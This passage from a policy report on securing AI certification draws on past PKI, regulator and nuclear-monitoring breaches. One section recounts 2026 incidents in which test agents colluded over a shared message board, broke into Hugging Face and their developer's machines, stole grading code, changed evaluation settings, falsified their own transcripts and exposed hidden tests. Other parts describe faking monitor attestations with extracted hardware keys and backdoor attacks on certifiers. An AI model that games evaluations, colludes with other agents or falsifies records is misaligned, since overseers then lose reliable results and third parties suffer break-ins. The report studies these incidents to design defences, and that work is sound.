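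Donner said, in remarks reported by CIO, that immediate revocation would have blocked some of the automatic traffic between government computers. The government therefore asked Microsoft to delay the update that would reject DigiNotar's certificates. The rest of the world received the update on 6 September and the Netherlands on 13 September, according to a letter to the Tweede Kamer. During that extra week, Dutch computers without the update continued to accept certificates that the government no longer trusted.

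DigiNotar was bankrupt by 20 September. According to another letter to the Tweede Kamer (2011), the government and the professional bodies had to make special arrangements to maintain traffic between the land registry, notaries and bailiffs after 28 September. The affair occupied the national crisis organisation for two weeks, according to the Inspectie Veiligheid en Justitie, the Dutch justice inspectorate. But ministers reported no serious disruption. Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, reported problems with the online services of a few municipalities and a delay of about six months to a new on-board computer for taxis.

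The phased replacement probably prevented worse disruption, but its legal basis was unclear. In Computers & Law (2013), the law professor Nico van Eijk questioned the government's authority to take over DigiNotar and to negotiate the delay with Microsoft. He also wanted the government to explain more openly how it had weighed continuity against security.

A larger issuer would have been harder to abandon. A similar attack hit Comodo in March 2011, when it had about a quarter of the world market, and ENISA observes that companies of that size may be too big to fail. A certifier that approved most of a country's hospital AI would be in the same position. Its certificates would also take longer to replace, because an AI system may need weeks of testing, while a website certificate requires little more than a check of who controls the site.

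The regulator could prepare by naming a second certifier in advance and having providers keep signed test records outside the first certifier's systems. Attestations from a TEE would be especially useful because they are signed by the hardware rather than the certifier. If the records were sound, the second certifier could issue a new certificate without repeating every test.

### What certificate transparency adds

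In 2011 browsers trusted about 600 certificate authorities, any of which could issue a certificate for any website. ENISA concluded that the system was only as secure as its weakest member. Google had no routine way to discover that a company in the Netherlands had issued a certificate for google.com.

Certificate transparency, which Google engineers proposed soon after the breach, helps site owners detect false certificates for their sites. Each certificate goes into public logs, and the operator of a log returns a signed receipt promising to publish the certificate within a set time, typically a day. Chrome has required these receipts for newly issued public certificates since 2018. An intruder at an issuer must therefore either publish a false certificate, where the site owner can find it, or keep it secret and have Chrome reject it.

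The log combines the hashes of its entries in pairs. For four certificates with hashes *h*₁ to *h*₄, it computes

*a* = H(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂), *b* = H(*h*₃ ‖ *h*₄), root = H(*a* ‖ *b*)

To prove that the third certificate is in the log, the operator supplies only *h*₄ and *a*. Anyone with the certificate can compute *h*₃, then *b*, then the root, and compare it with the published root. For a log with a million entries, such a proof needs only about 20 hashes. Another short proof shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries.

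With this system in place, Google could have seen the false certificate around 11 July 2011, more than three weeks before the large-scale spying began. But the log would not have stopped the intruder from creating the certificate, and browsers would still have needed to learn that it had been revoked. Somebody also has to watch the log. Google has staff for this, but the intruder made certificates for much smaller sites too, such as balatarin.com, whose owners may not have had time to check.

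Finding someone to watch for false certificates is harder in AI certification than on the web. A website's owner has a strong reason to report a false certificate in its name, because an impostor will use it against the site's visitors. An AI provider benefits from a false certificate for its own system, and may have paid the intruder for it, so it will complain only if someone else is using its name.

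Others therefore have to monitor the log. The certifier should compare every log entry with its own case files each day, essentially the check that exposed the intrusion at DigiNotar. It should do so on a computer that cannot sign certificates, so that one intruder is less likely to control both the signing and the checking. Rival providers have a commercial reason to question a surprising approval, and the log would be short enough for a regulator's staff to read in full.

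The watchers also need enough information to recognise a false entry. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, proposes a signed certificate that contains the hash of an audit package, which includes the test results, the rules applied and the decision. The same public mechanism would announce suspensions and revocations. To forge a certificate, an intruder would have to invent a complete set of test results to match it, and an inspector could request the package and check it for errors. However, if a bribed examiner approved an unsafe system through the normal procedure, the log entry would look like any other.

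ENISA's point about the weakest issuer applies to AI too. If a hospital accepts certificates from any approved certifier, an intruder can target the one with the poorest security. The register should name the certifier responsible for each AI system, and hospitals' software should reject a certificate from any other. Chrome's extra check on Google's sites worked similarly.

### Altered evaluation records at the European Medicines Agency

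Attackers broke into EMA in late 2020, while it was evaluating COVID-19 vaccines. Pfizer, BioNTech and Moderna acknowledged that the attackers had accessed documents related to their vaccine submissions, according to RAPS (2021), a professional society for regulatory staff. Some of the documents later appeared online.

In an update on 15 January 2021, EMA said that the leak included internal e-mails from November about the evaluation of the vaccines, and that the perpetrators had manipulated some of them before publishing them. A later update said that the individual e-mails were authentic, but that the perpetrators had selected and combined material from different users, made screenshots from several mailboxes and added titles. EMA warned that the result could undermine trust in vaccines.

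EMA's updates refer to the attackers only as perpetrators. The editing of the stolen e-mails suggests that the attackers were more likely to have wanted to influence public opinion than to sell trade secrets, since a thief who wanted to sell them would have had little reason to retitle the e-mails or publish them at all. However, the people who stole the documents may not have been the ones who edited them.

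Approvals continued on schedule. The NHS's *Cyberattack on European Medicines Agency* summarises an EMA statement that the regulatory network remained fully functional and that the timetable for COVID-19 medicines had not changed. Two COVID-19 vaccines received EU marketing authorisations around the turn of the year. The lasting damage was to confidentiality and to the public record of how EMA had reached its decisions. EMA could repair that record only by explaining what the attackers had done.

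Suppose an examiner at an AI certifier writes on Monday that the patient-ranking system performs badly on children. The provider fixes the fault, and on Thursday the examiner writes that the new version passes. An attacker could publish only Monday's message, unaltered, under the title "Approved despite danger to children". A competitor might welcome the leak, and hospitals might stop using a safe product.

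Digital signatures protect against a forged report but not against this kind of selective leak. If the examiner had signed every e-mail, the signature on Monday's message would only make the leak more convincing. The certifier needs evidence about the complete file. On the day of its decision, it could combine the hashes of all the documents in the case into a single root hash, as a transparency log does, and publish it. After a leak, it could release Thursday's message with a short proof that the message was in the file on that day, and keep everything else secret. Each document's hash would need to include a random number, as in a cryptographic commitment, so that outsiders could not confirm guesses about the documents still secret.

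This would refute the claim that the certifier invented its explanation after the leak, but it would not reach everyone who saw the original story. The certifier can also limit the damage in advance by publishing a summary of its examiners' concerns and how they resolved them, so that a leaked e-mail about a known problem is less surprising.

### CISA's records of weaknesses at chemical plants

CISA used its Chemical Security Assessment Tool to collect information from plants that terrorists might attack. An intruder had access to the tool from 23 to 26 January 2024. According to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*, the following material may have been exposed:

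- Top-Screen surveys, in which plants report the dangerous chemicals they hold
- Security Vulnerability Assessments
- Site Security Plans
- submissions to the Personnel Surety Program, which checks people with access to the plants for links to terrorism

In a letter of 20 June, CISA (2024) added user accounts to the list and told participants that it had found no evidence that anyone had removed data. The Record reported that CISA also said it had encrypted all the data and that the keys were "hidden from the type of access the threat actor had". If that is correct, an intruder who copied the files could not have read them.

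Although there was no evidence of theft, Cybersecurity Dive reported that CISA could not rule it out and had notified organisations representing more than 100,000 people. The attacker remained unidentified and cannot be inferred from the target, since a saboteur, an extortionist or a foreign state could each want a list of a plant's weaknesses.

The intrusion also affected a second system, which officials used to share security assessment tools. CISA took both offline immediately, according to a statement quoted by Security Affairs. This protected the remaining data but left users without access to either system.

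An AI certifier's vulnerability findings would be at least as attractive to attackers. Someone who stole the findings on a hospital system could learn which patient records it misjudges and exploit the fault until the provider repaired it. The letter to chemical plants went out nearly five months after the intrusion. A certifier should warn providers within days, even before it knows whether the intruder read anything, because providers can begin repairs without proof of theft.

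Model weights need different protection from vulnerability findings. A provider can repair a weakness after the findings leak, but nobody can recall stolen weights. Weights are easier to guard because their size makes them slow to transfer. An intruder could send out a 500-gigabyte model in about 11 hours over a connection of 100 megabits per second, well within the length of the CISA intrusion. If the certifier limited the outgoing connection to 1 megabit per second, the transfer would take 46 days, giving staff more time to notice. The limit would not protect vulnerability findings, since a few pages of text would still take less than a second to send.

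Encryption is more useful for the findings, if an intruder who takes over the storage system cannot also get the keys. The certifier should use a separate key for each provider, so that one stolen key does not open every file. It should also delete details of a weakness once the provider has fixed it and any appeal is over. The safest choice for weights is not to store them. A test inside a TEE, as in Attestable Audits, can leave the certifier with only a hash and a score.

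### Testing SFAIR's assumption about outsiders

SFAIR's threat model assumes that outsiders can find software flaws but cannot physically access the machines or exploit hardware flaws. More kinds of people might attack an AI certifier than the hackers and hacktivists Elahi and colleagues name.

| Outside attacker | Likely aim | Resources beyond software skills |
|---|---|---|
| Hacktivist | Embarrass the regulator or stop its work | Usually few |
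| Criminal group | Sell weights or findings, or demand a ransom | Money for bribes and for buying access |
| Hacker hired by a provider | Obtain a false certificate or damage a rival | The provider's knowledge of the tests and its account with the certifier |
| State intelligence service | Take weights, find weaknesses in hospitals, or influence approvals | Recruited employees, hardware laboratories, legal power over hosts and networks |

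The DigiNotar and CISA cases partly support SFAIR's assumption. DigiNotar kept its certificate servers in a heavily secured room, but the intruder reached them over the network. At CISA, the attackers exploited flaws in commercial software. There is no sign in either case that the attackers needed to tamper with hardware, so strong protection against software attacks would prevent a good deal of harm.

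The DigiNotar intruder gained full administrative rights, and with them the powers of a trusted employee. Someone with a stolen staff account at SFAIR's regulator could likewise operate the assessor, and could alter the test inputs or approve a result. SFAIR's threat model leaves out the regulator's own staff, so it also leaves out an outsider who has taken over their accounts. Requiring two people to approve each change would help against both.

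The assumption that an outsider has no physical access to the hardware is less safe when the attacker is a state. A state may be able to get that access by recruiting a technician at the cloud host or compelling the host to cooperate.

Some hardware attacks do not require access to the regulator's or the host's machines. An attacker could buy a similar server, extract its attestation key in private with a method like TEE.fail, and use the key to sign false reports about a monitor in a distant data centre. To deceive the regulator, the attacker would also have to intercept the monitor's messages, which a state with power over the network could do. The hardware part is cheap enough that a capable criminal group might manage it too. The regulator can make this attack much harder by registering the individual processor that runs each monitor and rejecting reports signed by any other.

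The late-2026 rise in AI-assisted attacks strengthens outsiders. AI agents can search for software flaws quickly and try them against many targets, which gives a hacktivist with little training some of the abilities of a skilled team. A certifier can no longer expect to escape attention because it is small or obscure. The rise doesn't weaken SFAIR's assumption about physical access, since an AI agent cannot open a server.

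An attacker's speed matters as much as their skill. DigiNotar had 23 days to notice its intruder between the first entry and the first false certificate. If AI agents shortened that to one day, a weekly comparison of certificates with case files would often come too late. Faster monitoring would help, but the certifier can also slow the attacker down. For example, hospitals' software could refuse any new certificate until it had been in the public log for three days. That would give the certifier's staff time to find and cancel a false certificate before any hospital relied on it, and a provider that has waited weeks for its tests can usually wait three more days.

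## AI agents that attacked their own evaluation in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents attacked a target they had chosen themselves, rather than one picked by a human hacker. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and about 700 of the agents under test joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Days later, other agents took control of some of OpenAI's own research machines. A certifier can't protect itself from such attacks just by keeping hackers out, because the attacker may be the AI system it is testing.

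### What happened at Hugging Face

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and must break in to retrieve a secret string called a flag. According to OpenAI's August technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and some may be impossible. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they shared a service for installing software and found they could leave messages there.

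METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board between 8 and 13 July. METR evaluates AI models, and two of its staff worked at OpenAI's offices for six days with a colleague from Redwood Research. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never used the board. But of the 533 agents active on it as the attack grew, over 90% quickly joined in. According to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, about 95% of the participants ran an unreleased research model and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

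*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) summarises Hugging Face's findings. The company recovered records of about 17,600 agent actions. The agents reached internal passwords and keys, and five customer datasets that appeared to contain benchmark material. Hugging Face found no unauthorised software change that had reached its users. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI realised on 20 July that its own agents were responsible.

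### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI first said, on 21 July, that the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the test solutions (iTnews, *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating*). METR concluded that they did it mainly to find out how the grader worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents could already produce the correct flag for any task, but they expected the grader to read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI had never implemented this check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

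OpenAI's August report still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR's explanation fits the evidence better, because many of the agents had already concluded that their tasks were impossible and had little use for an answer key. If METR is right, a certifier that protects only its answers leaves its grading software open to attack.

METR also found agents that risked failing their own task so that other agents could learn from the result. Failing any agent caught cheating may therefore be a weak deterrent when a certifier runs many copies of a model at once.

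### Effects on the evaluation

The attack on OpenAI's own machines on 19 July matters more for certification because it gave the agents access to the evaluation itself. These agents ran on a different unreleased model. OpenAI's report says that they regained administrator access with secrets that earlier agents had left in shared storage. A later OpenAI statement, quoted in *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026), says that five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on the research machines, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code. METR did not examine this attack because its agreement with OpenAI covered only events up to 13 July.

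| Security goal | Effect | What investigators know about its extent |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Theft of private grading code | Five agents, 19 July |
| Confidentiality | Theft of private benchmark files from Hugging Face | At least two archives; agents also copied some private data into public datasets |
| Integrity | Changes to evaluation settings | The same five agents, 19 July |
| Integrity | Substitution of a false software image for a trusted one used in tests | OpenAI found no sign that any test ran it |
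| Integrity | False entries in the agents' own records | About 7% of the transcripts METR examined, all on a small scale |
| Availability | Outage of the shared software service | Late on 4 July, after heavy use by agents in an earlier run |
| Availability | Suspension of ExploitGym | OpenAI blocked the test from running from 20 July |

The two investigations disagree about the false entries. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. But in the records OpenAI supplied for the investigation, METR found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent had falsified what a command did or returned. These cases were obvious trials, but METR could not rule out having missed subtler ones. A certifier should conservatively assume that the records were unreliable, because the tested system may have written them.

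The leaks will also cause problems after the incident ends. A developer can train a model on stolen benchmark files, and a model that has seen the grading code can aim for whatever the code rewards. OpenAI can restore a changed setting in minutes, but it has to replace leaked questions and grading methods.

### When a defence stops the testing

The agents took down a software service for about a day. OpenAI's response caused the longest interruption in the table, keeping ExploitGym disabled for weeks. OpenAI was right to stop the test, but a certifier that did the same would leave applicants waiting for results.

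OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that an outside tester, the UK's AI Security Institute, had given agents live internet access to make test conditions closer to a real attacker's. The institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another company's models. The institute stopped the evaluations and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. At Irregular, a security testing company, a configuration error connected a supposedly isolated test to the internet. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and the model broke into the real site. Irregular also paused its evaluations.

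A tester could go further and cut off live internet access for all its evaluations. That would protect other people's websites, but the tester could no longer observe how a model behaves on the live web. Suppose the hospital's AI system looks up drug warnings online before it ranks a patient. Offline tests would not show the certifier what the system does when a page fails to load or requires a password. The certifier could supply a recorded copy of the relevant pages, but a copy cannot respond to every action, and the model may recognise it as a test. If live access remains too risky, the certificate should exclude internet use or state that it is untested.

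### Listing the AI by what it can do

In SFAIR's threat model, a "compromised AI" is a system that changes after approval. The July agents do not fit this description because they attacked during testing, before any approval, and no outsider had manipulated them. OpenAI attributes their behaviour to training that sometimes rewarded models for cheating and for probing their surroundings.

SFAIR's comparison with the approved copy would therefore miss the problem, because both copies would have the same habit. It would miss a trigger planted before approval for the same reason. SFAIR also keeps the approved copy in the same virtual machine as the assessor, which marks the test. This is fairly safe for a program that can only classify photographs, but less safe for an agent that can run commands, because the agent could try to tamper with the assessor.

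Elahi and colleagues allow for an AI system that interferes with the regulator's tools, but their description needs to cover a wider range of causes. The simplest solution is to leave out the cause. A threat model could instead state what the AI system can reach, what it can change and what it may be able to discover. An entry for an agent might read: "The AI under test can run any program on one machine, which the certifier wipes after each run. It may find unknown software flaws, and anything one copy learns may reach the others. It cannot reach the grader, future questions or the official records." The certifier would have to test that last claim, because OpenAI also believed its agents were isolated.

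This entry applies whether or not the AI system has intentions. METR quotes agents that recognised the attack as out of scope and joined anyway, in part to help their "peers". Readers may interpret this as a plan or as text produced by a model that training had rewarded for finishing tasks, but the certifier has to keep the agent away from the grading code in either case. The model at Irregular appears to have mistaken a real website for part of the exercise, and the site's owner still suffered a break-in.

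Knowing what caused the behaviour still helps a developer change the training and a certifier judge which attacks are likely. In METR's transcripts, the agents reasoned openly about deceiving the automated grader and showed no sign of trying to deceive people. A monitor that read their reasoning could have caught them, but a certifier should not assume that every model's reasoning will be this explicit.

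### What July predicts about ordinary tests

OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario". It depended on impossible tasks, very long runs, a shared channel and missing safeguards. In later experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products can reduce attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones.

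The security specialist Thomas Ptacek, quoted by Willison (2026), saw little new in the model's abilities. He believes that an open model from 2025 with suitable tools could do the same in most networks, and that people were surprised only because they had assumed OpenAI's isolation was better. If he is right, certifiers have more reason to worry, because few public authorities will build stronger isolation than OpenAI did.

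By contrast, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay by one of METR's investigators, calls the incident "a major warning shot" and possibly the last one. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* notes that an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board in late May but neither stopped the work nor told senior staff. Part of the pattern had therefore already appeared in training, which weakens the description of July as an outlier.

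Before GPT-5.6 Sol's release, METR ran a more routine test to estimate how long a task the model could complete, measured by the time a person would need. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that the model sometimes exposed hidden tests or extracted source code that contained information about the answer. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours if it counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it left them out and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three estimates reliable. Such behaviour could leave a certifier without a reliable result even if no agent leaves its test machine.

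The disagreement is partly about which tests count as ordinary. A patient-ranking system that receives a record and returns a number has no means of attacking a network, so the July incident has little relevance to it. The incident is far more relevant to an agent with tools and hours to work. Tests for dangerous abilities often run without safeguards on purpose, so the lack of safeguards in OpenAI's test, one of its unusual conditions, is normal for tests of that kind.

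OpenAI's hundredfold reduction is encouraging for products, but attacks would still occur in large test programmes. If safeguards cut the share of runs that attack the infrastructure from 5% to 0.05%, a certifier running 10,000 tests should expect about five attacks. On 19 July, five agents were enough to change the settings and take the grading code.

### Keeping the grader out of reach

The grader should run on a separate machine that the tested system cannot contact. When the run ends, the certifier can collect the answer and mark it on that machine, handling the answer file as if it might contain an attack. Neither machine should hold the questions for later tests. If the grader is itself an AI model, it should come from a different developer. METR had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to help read the transcripts, and it warned that these analysis agents were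 often unreliable.

Each run needs its own credentials, which should give access only to what the task requires and expire when the run ends. OpenAI had given many test runs the same password for the software service, and agents turned this ordinary access into administrator rights. A certifier can avoid the shared service by installing the necessary software before the test. Wiping the machine afterwards removes anything the next agent could use. Leftover material was also a problem in the institute's test, where GPT-5.6 Sol reused a credential that another company's agent had left in public.

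The official record has to come from outside the tested machine. The certifier can log network traffic and commands at a point the agent cannot write to, compare that log with the agent's own account, and investigate any difference. KNOX's chain of hashes would reveal later edits, but it would also preserve any entry the agent falsified before KNOX recorded it.

Better records only help if someone can act on them. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced it to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. A certifier should give the authority to pause a test to someone who does not depend on the test finishing on time.

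A certifier should also check that its tasks are possible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Before using a task, the certifier could require a person or a trusted program to solve it once under the same conditions. If it includes impossible tasks to see whether an agent gives up honestly, it should run them separately under the strictest isolation.

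Independent investigators also need access after an incident. OpenAI gave METR more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and let it return twice, but OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the published report. A reader of the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, called for the kind of access that American transport accident investigators have. Before the first test, a certifier could write such access into its contract with the provider, including the right to examine attacks on the certifier's own systems and publish the findings.

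## When monitoring or certificate checks stop working

An attacker can undermine a certification system by stopping its checks from running, without stealing or forging anything. SFAIR and Attestable Audits leave attacks on availability out of their threat models, so neither design settles what a deployed AI system should do when its monitor stops responding or a hospital cannot look up the system's certificate. Nuclear inspectors and browser makers have dealt with missing checks for years, and the withdrawal of two AI models in June 2026 gives some idea of the disruption caused by stopping a system that people depend on.

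### The cameras in Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, it installed cameras and instruments there in addition to those under Iran's basic safeguards agreement. The added equipment helped give the agency what it calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of what Iran had produced.

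In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the deal's voluntary measures. According to the IAEA's *Iran Turns off Twenty-Seven Cameras* (2022), Iran and the agency agreed that the monitoring equipment would keep running and that inspectors could service it every three months, but the recordings would stay in Iran under seal. The agency hoped to use them to reconstruct the missing period if Iran returned to the deal. In June 2021 an incident at a centrifuge-parts workshop in Karaj damaged some of the equipment and destroyed data. Iran allowed replacement cameras in December, but the agency could not rule out that the workshop had made parts in the meantime.

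In June 2022 Iran ordered the removal of the extra equipment, including 27 cameras that had watched centrifuge production, uranium mines and storage sites, according to The Iran Primer's *Part 3*. World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras* reported that about 40 cameras under the basic agreement stayed. The IAEA estimated that it might still be able to check Iran's declarations if the interruption lasted no more than three to four weeks, but it lasted much longer. In September 2025 the IAEA (2025) wrote that it had "lost continuity of knowledge" about Iran's centrifuges, some of their main parts, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, "which it will not be possible to restore".

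By then the IAEA had also lost track of nuclear material. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran has not let inspectors back into those sites. The IAEA (2025) told its board that inspectors had returned to many undamaged sites later that year. In February 2026 the agency stopped all fieldwork in Iran because of a new war, and by early June it had resumed inspections only at the Bushehr power plant. The IAEA (2026) said it had been unable to verify 440 kg of highly enriched uranium for almost a year.

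The IAEA does not know exactly where one Iranian enrichment plant is. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that Iran declared the plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing began that day.

### Why a later inspection cannot fill the gap

Suppose inspectors counted 1,000 centrifuge rotors before the cameras went off, and Iran later declares 1,300. If the workshops made 500 new rotors and somebody hid 200 of them, the inspectors would still count 1,300, matching the declaration. Cameras record production as it happens, but a later inspection finds only what is left and what the inspected party chooses to show.

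If an AI system's monitor stopped reporting from Tuesday to Friday, the provider could swap models and restore the approved one before the monitor came back, and every hash would match on Friday.

An AI certifier has one advantage over nuclear inspectors, because the provider's customers may hold an independent record. If a hospital kept its requests and the answers from the days when monitoring was down, the certifier could check a sample against its preserved copy of the model. Without such records, it should list those days as unverified in its register and not assume that nothing happened.

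The Iranian case also suggests some precautions. A monitor that loses its connection should keep recording and deliver signed logs later, much like the sealed recordings. It should store a second copy where neither the provider nor the host can reach it, since data was lost at Karaj and the agency needed Iran's consent to see the rest. The certifier should decide in advance how long a gap it can tolerate, and repeat the original tests after any longer gap. The inspectors at Isfahan had no baseline for later visits, so a certificate should take effect only after the monitor has delivered its first readings.

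The certifier also needs a rule for assigning blame when checks stop. In November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" over inspections at its bombed nuclear sites (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). A year earlier, Iran's representative had blamed the situation on the American and Israeli attacks (Najafi, 2025, *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*). *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that inspectors could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or treat the refusal itself as a procedural violation.

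That is reasonable when a provider refuses to let the certifier in. Presuming the same whenever a monitor goes silent would be a mistake, because a competitor could then get an honest provider punished by cutting its connection.

### What a browser does when nobody answers

For years, browsers could find out whether a website's certificate had been revoked by asking the company that issued it, using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). The check worked as follows:

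1. The website sends its certificate, and the browser checks the signature, the site's name and the dates.
2. The browser finds the address of the issuer's status service in the certificate and asks about that certificate.
3. The service sends back a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown".
4. If the answer is "revoked", the browser refuses the connection. If no answer arrives in time, the browser either connects anyway or refuses.

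Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free website certificates, says most software is designed to "fail open", meaning it connects even when it can't check a certificate's status. Browser makers chose this because the status services were notoriously overloaded and unstable, according to heise online's *Schedule published*, and a stricter browser would often have blocked safe websites.

But failing open made the check nearly useless against the attackers who mattered most. To exploit a stolen certificate, an attacker normally has to redirect the victim's traffic, as happened after the DigiNotar breach. An attacker who can do that can usually block the status request too.

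Website owners could choose to fail closed. In a method called stapling, the website fetches a recent signed status for its certificate and sends both to the browser. A "Must-Staple" mark in the certificate means the browser should refuse the connection if the status is missing. The security researcher Helme explains that Must-Staple never became popular because it made a site's availability depend on a status service that its owner did not control.

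### Revocation lists and shorter certificates

Let's Encrypt has since abandoned OCSP. From 7 May 2025 it left the OCSP address out of new certificates and rejected requests for Must-Staple, according to its *Removing OCSP URLs from Certificates*. One reason was privacy, since each query could reveal to the issuer which website someone at a particular internet address was visiting. Let's Encrypt adds that the service also took considerable resources to run.

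It now publishes lists of revoked certificates instead. Browser makers can collect such lists and distribute them in compressed form, as Mozilla does for Firefox with CRLite. The browser then checks its own copy, so an attacker who intercepts a single connection has no status request to block. To hide a revocation, the attacker would have to keep the browser from updating its list.

Certificate lifetimes are also getting shorter, a trend that WordPress VIP (2025), a web hosting service, mentioned when it announced the end of its support for stapling. A certificate expires without any message that an attacker could block, so a shorter lifetime limits how long a stolen key is useful. One Let's Encrypt certificate shown on Wikimedia Phabricator, where Wikipedia's engineers track their work, was valid for about 90 days, from 8 May to 6 August 2025. If a thief stole such a certificate's key on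 a random day and nobody checked for revocation, the key would remain useful for 45 days on average. With a six-day certificate, the average would be three days.

However, a shorter certificate lifetime makes the website more dependent on its issuer. If a site renews its certificate when a third of the lifetime remains, it can withstand a 30-day outage at the issuer with a 90-day certificate, but only a two-day outage with a six-day one.

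Both methods suit AI certification. A national register of 5,000 AI certificates, at 200 bytes each, would take up one megabyte, so every hospital could download the whole list each hour without revealing which products it used. Because the certifier signs the list, hospitals could also get it from any server that had a copy, and an attacker would have to block all of those servers to stop them. But the certifier should test any change to the system before making it. Wikimedia's engineers reported problems in production after the OCSP addresses disappeared from new certificates.

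### Two AI models withdrawn in June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of cyber defenders. Three days later the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. For users, the effect was much like a sudden certificate revocation, although no certifier was involved.

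The government feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern could use the models, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). It had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. An administration official told Axios that Anthropic had declined an earlier request to pause the release and that the government needed several weeks to strengthen its own defences, according to RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told Congress that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). If officials were right about the danger, acting without warning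 made sense, because a foreign intelligence service could have exploited the models during any notice period.

Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had revealed only minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. The directive's legal basis was also uncertain, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether using a model over the internet counts as an export.

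The shutdown affected people with no connection to the military. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company with developers in Canada, relied on Anthropic's models for its legal software and sued the government, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Although the shutdown was a security measure, it also interrupted safety testing, because the UK's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while evaluating them. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse the restrictions, and that many of them feared the order would weaken American cyber defences. Lawsuits naturally describe damage in strong terms, and Anthropic's older models remained available,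 which probably helped many customers.

On 26 June the government let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refused harmless requests more often. The government withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order.

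The original order restricted only foreign nationals. It became a complete shutdown because Anthropic could not separate them from other users. A certifier that may want to restrict only part of a service has to prepare for it. For example, if it might need to stop the patient-ranking system from assessing children, it should require a separate switch for that function and test the switch before issuing the certificate.

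### Failing open and failing closed

Suppose a hospital's software cannot find out whether the AI system's certificate is still valid. Let *p* be the probability that the certifier has revoked it because of a dangerous fault. Let *H* be the daily harm from running a faulty system, compared with switching it off, and let *B* be the daily harm from switching off a sound one. On average, failing open costs *pH* a day and failing closed costs (1 − *p*)*B*. Failing closed is therefore better when

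*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*)

The dispute in June 2026 was largely about *H*. The government believed that continued access could help foreign military intelligence, while Anthropic argued that the reported technique gave attackers almost nothing new.

The formula assumes that *p* is fixed, but *p* changes as attackers adapt to the rule, and any fixed rule gives them a reason to use the attack it handles worst. If hospitals fail open, a provider with a revoked certificate gains by blocking the check, so a failed check is more likely to hide a revocation and *p* rises. If hospitals fail closed, a competitor or extortionist can shut down a lawful service by blocking the same check. A larger share of failed checks then involves sound systems, so *p* falls.

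*Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) demonstrates a similar problem inside AI systems. A "certifier" in this paper is a program that tries to prove that small changes to an input could not have altered a model's answer. When the proof fails, the system withholds the answer and uses a fallback, such as a human operator. Making 1% of the training data malicious reduced the share of answers that the certifier could certify by up to 95 percentage points, which sent most of the work to the fallback. A hospital that plans to fail closed likewise needs enough trained nurses to rank every patient, possibly for days.

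### A ten-day blockage at one hospital

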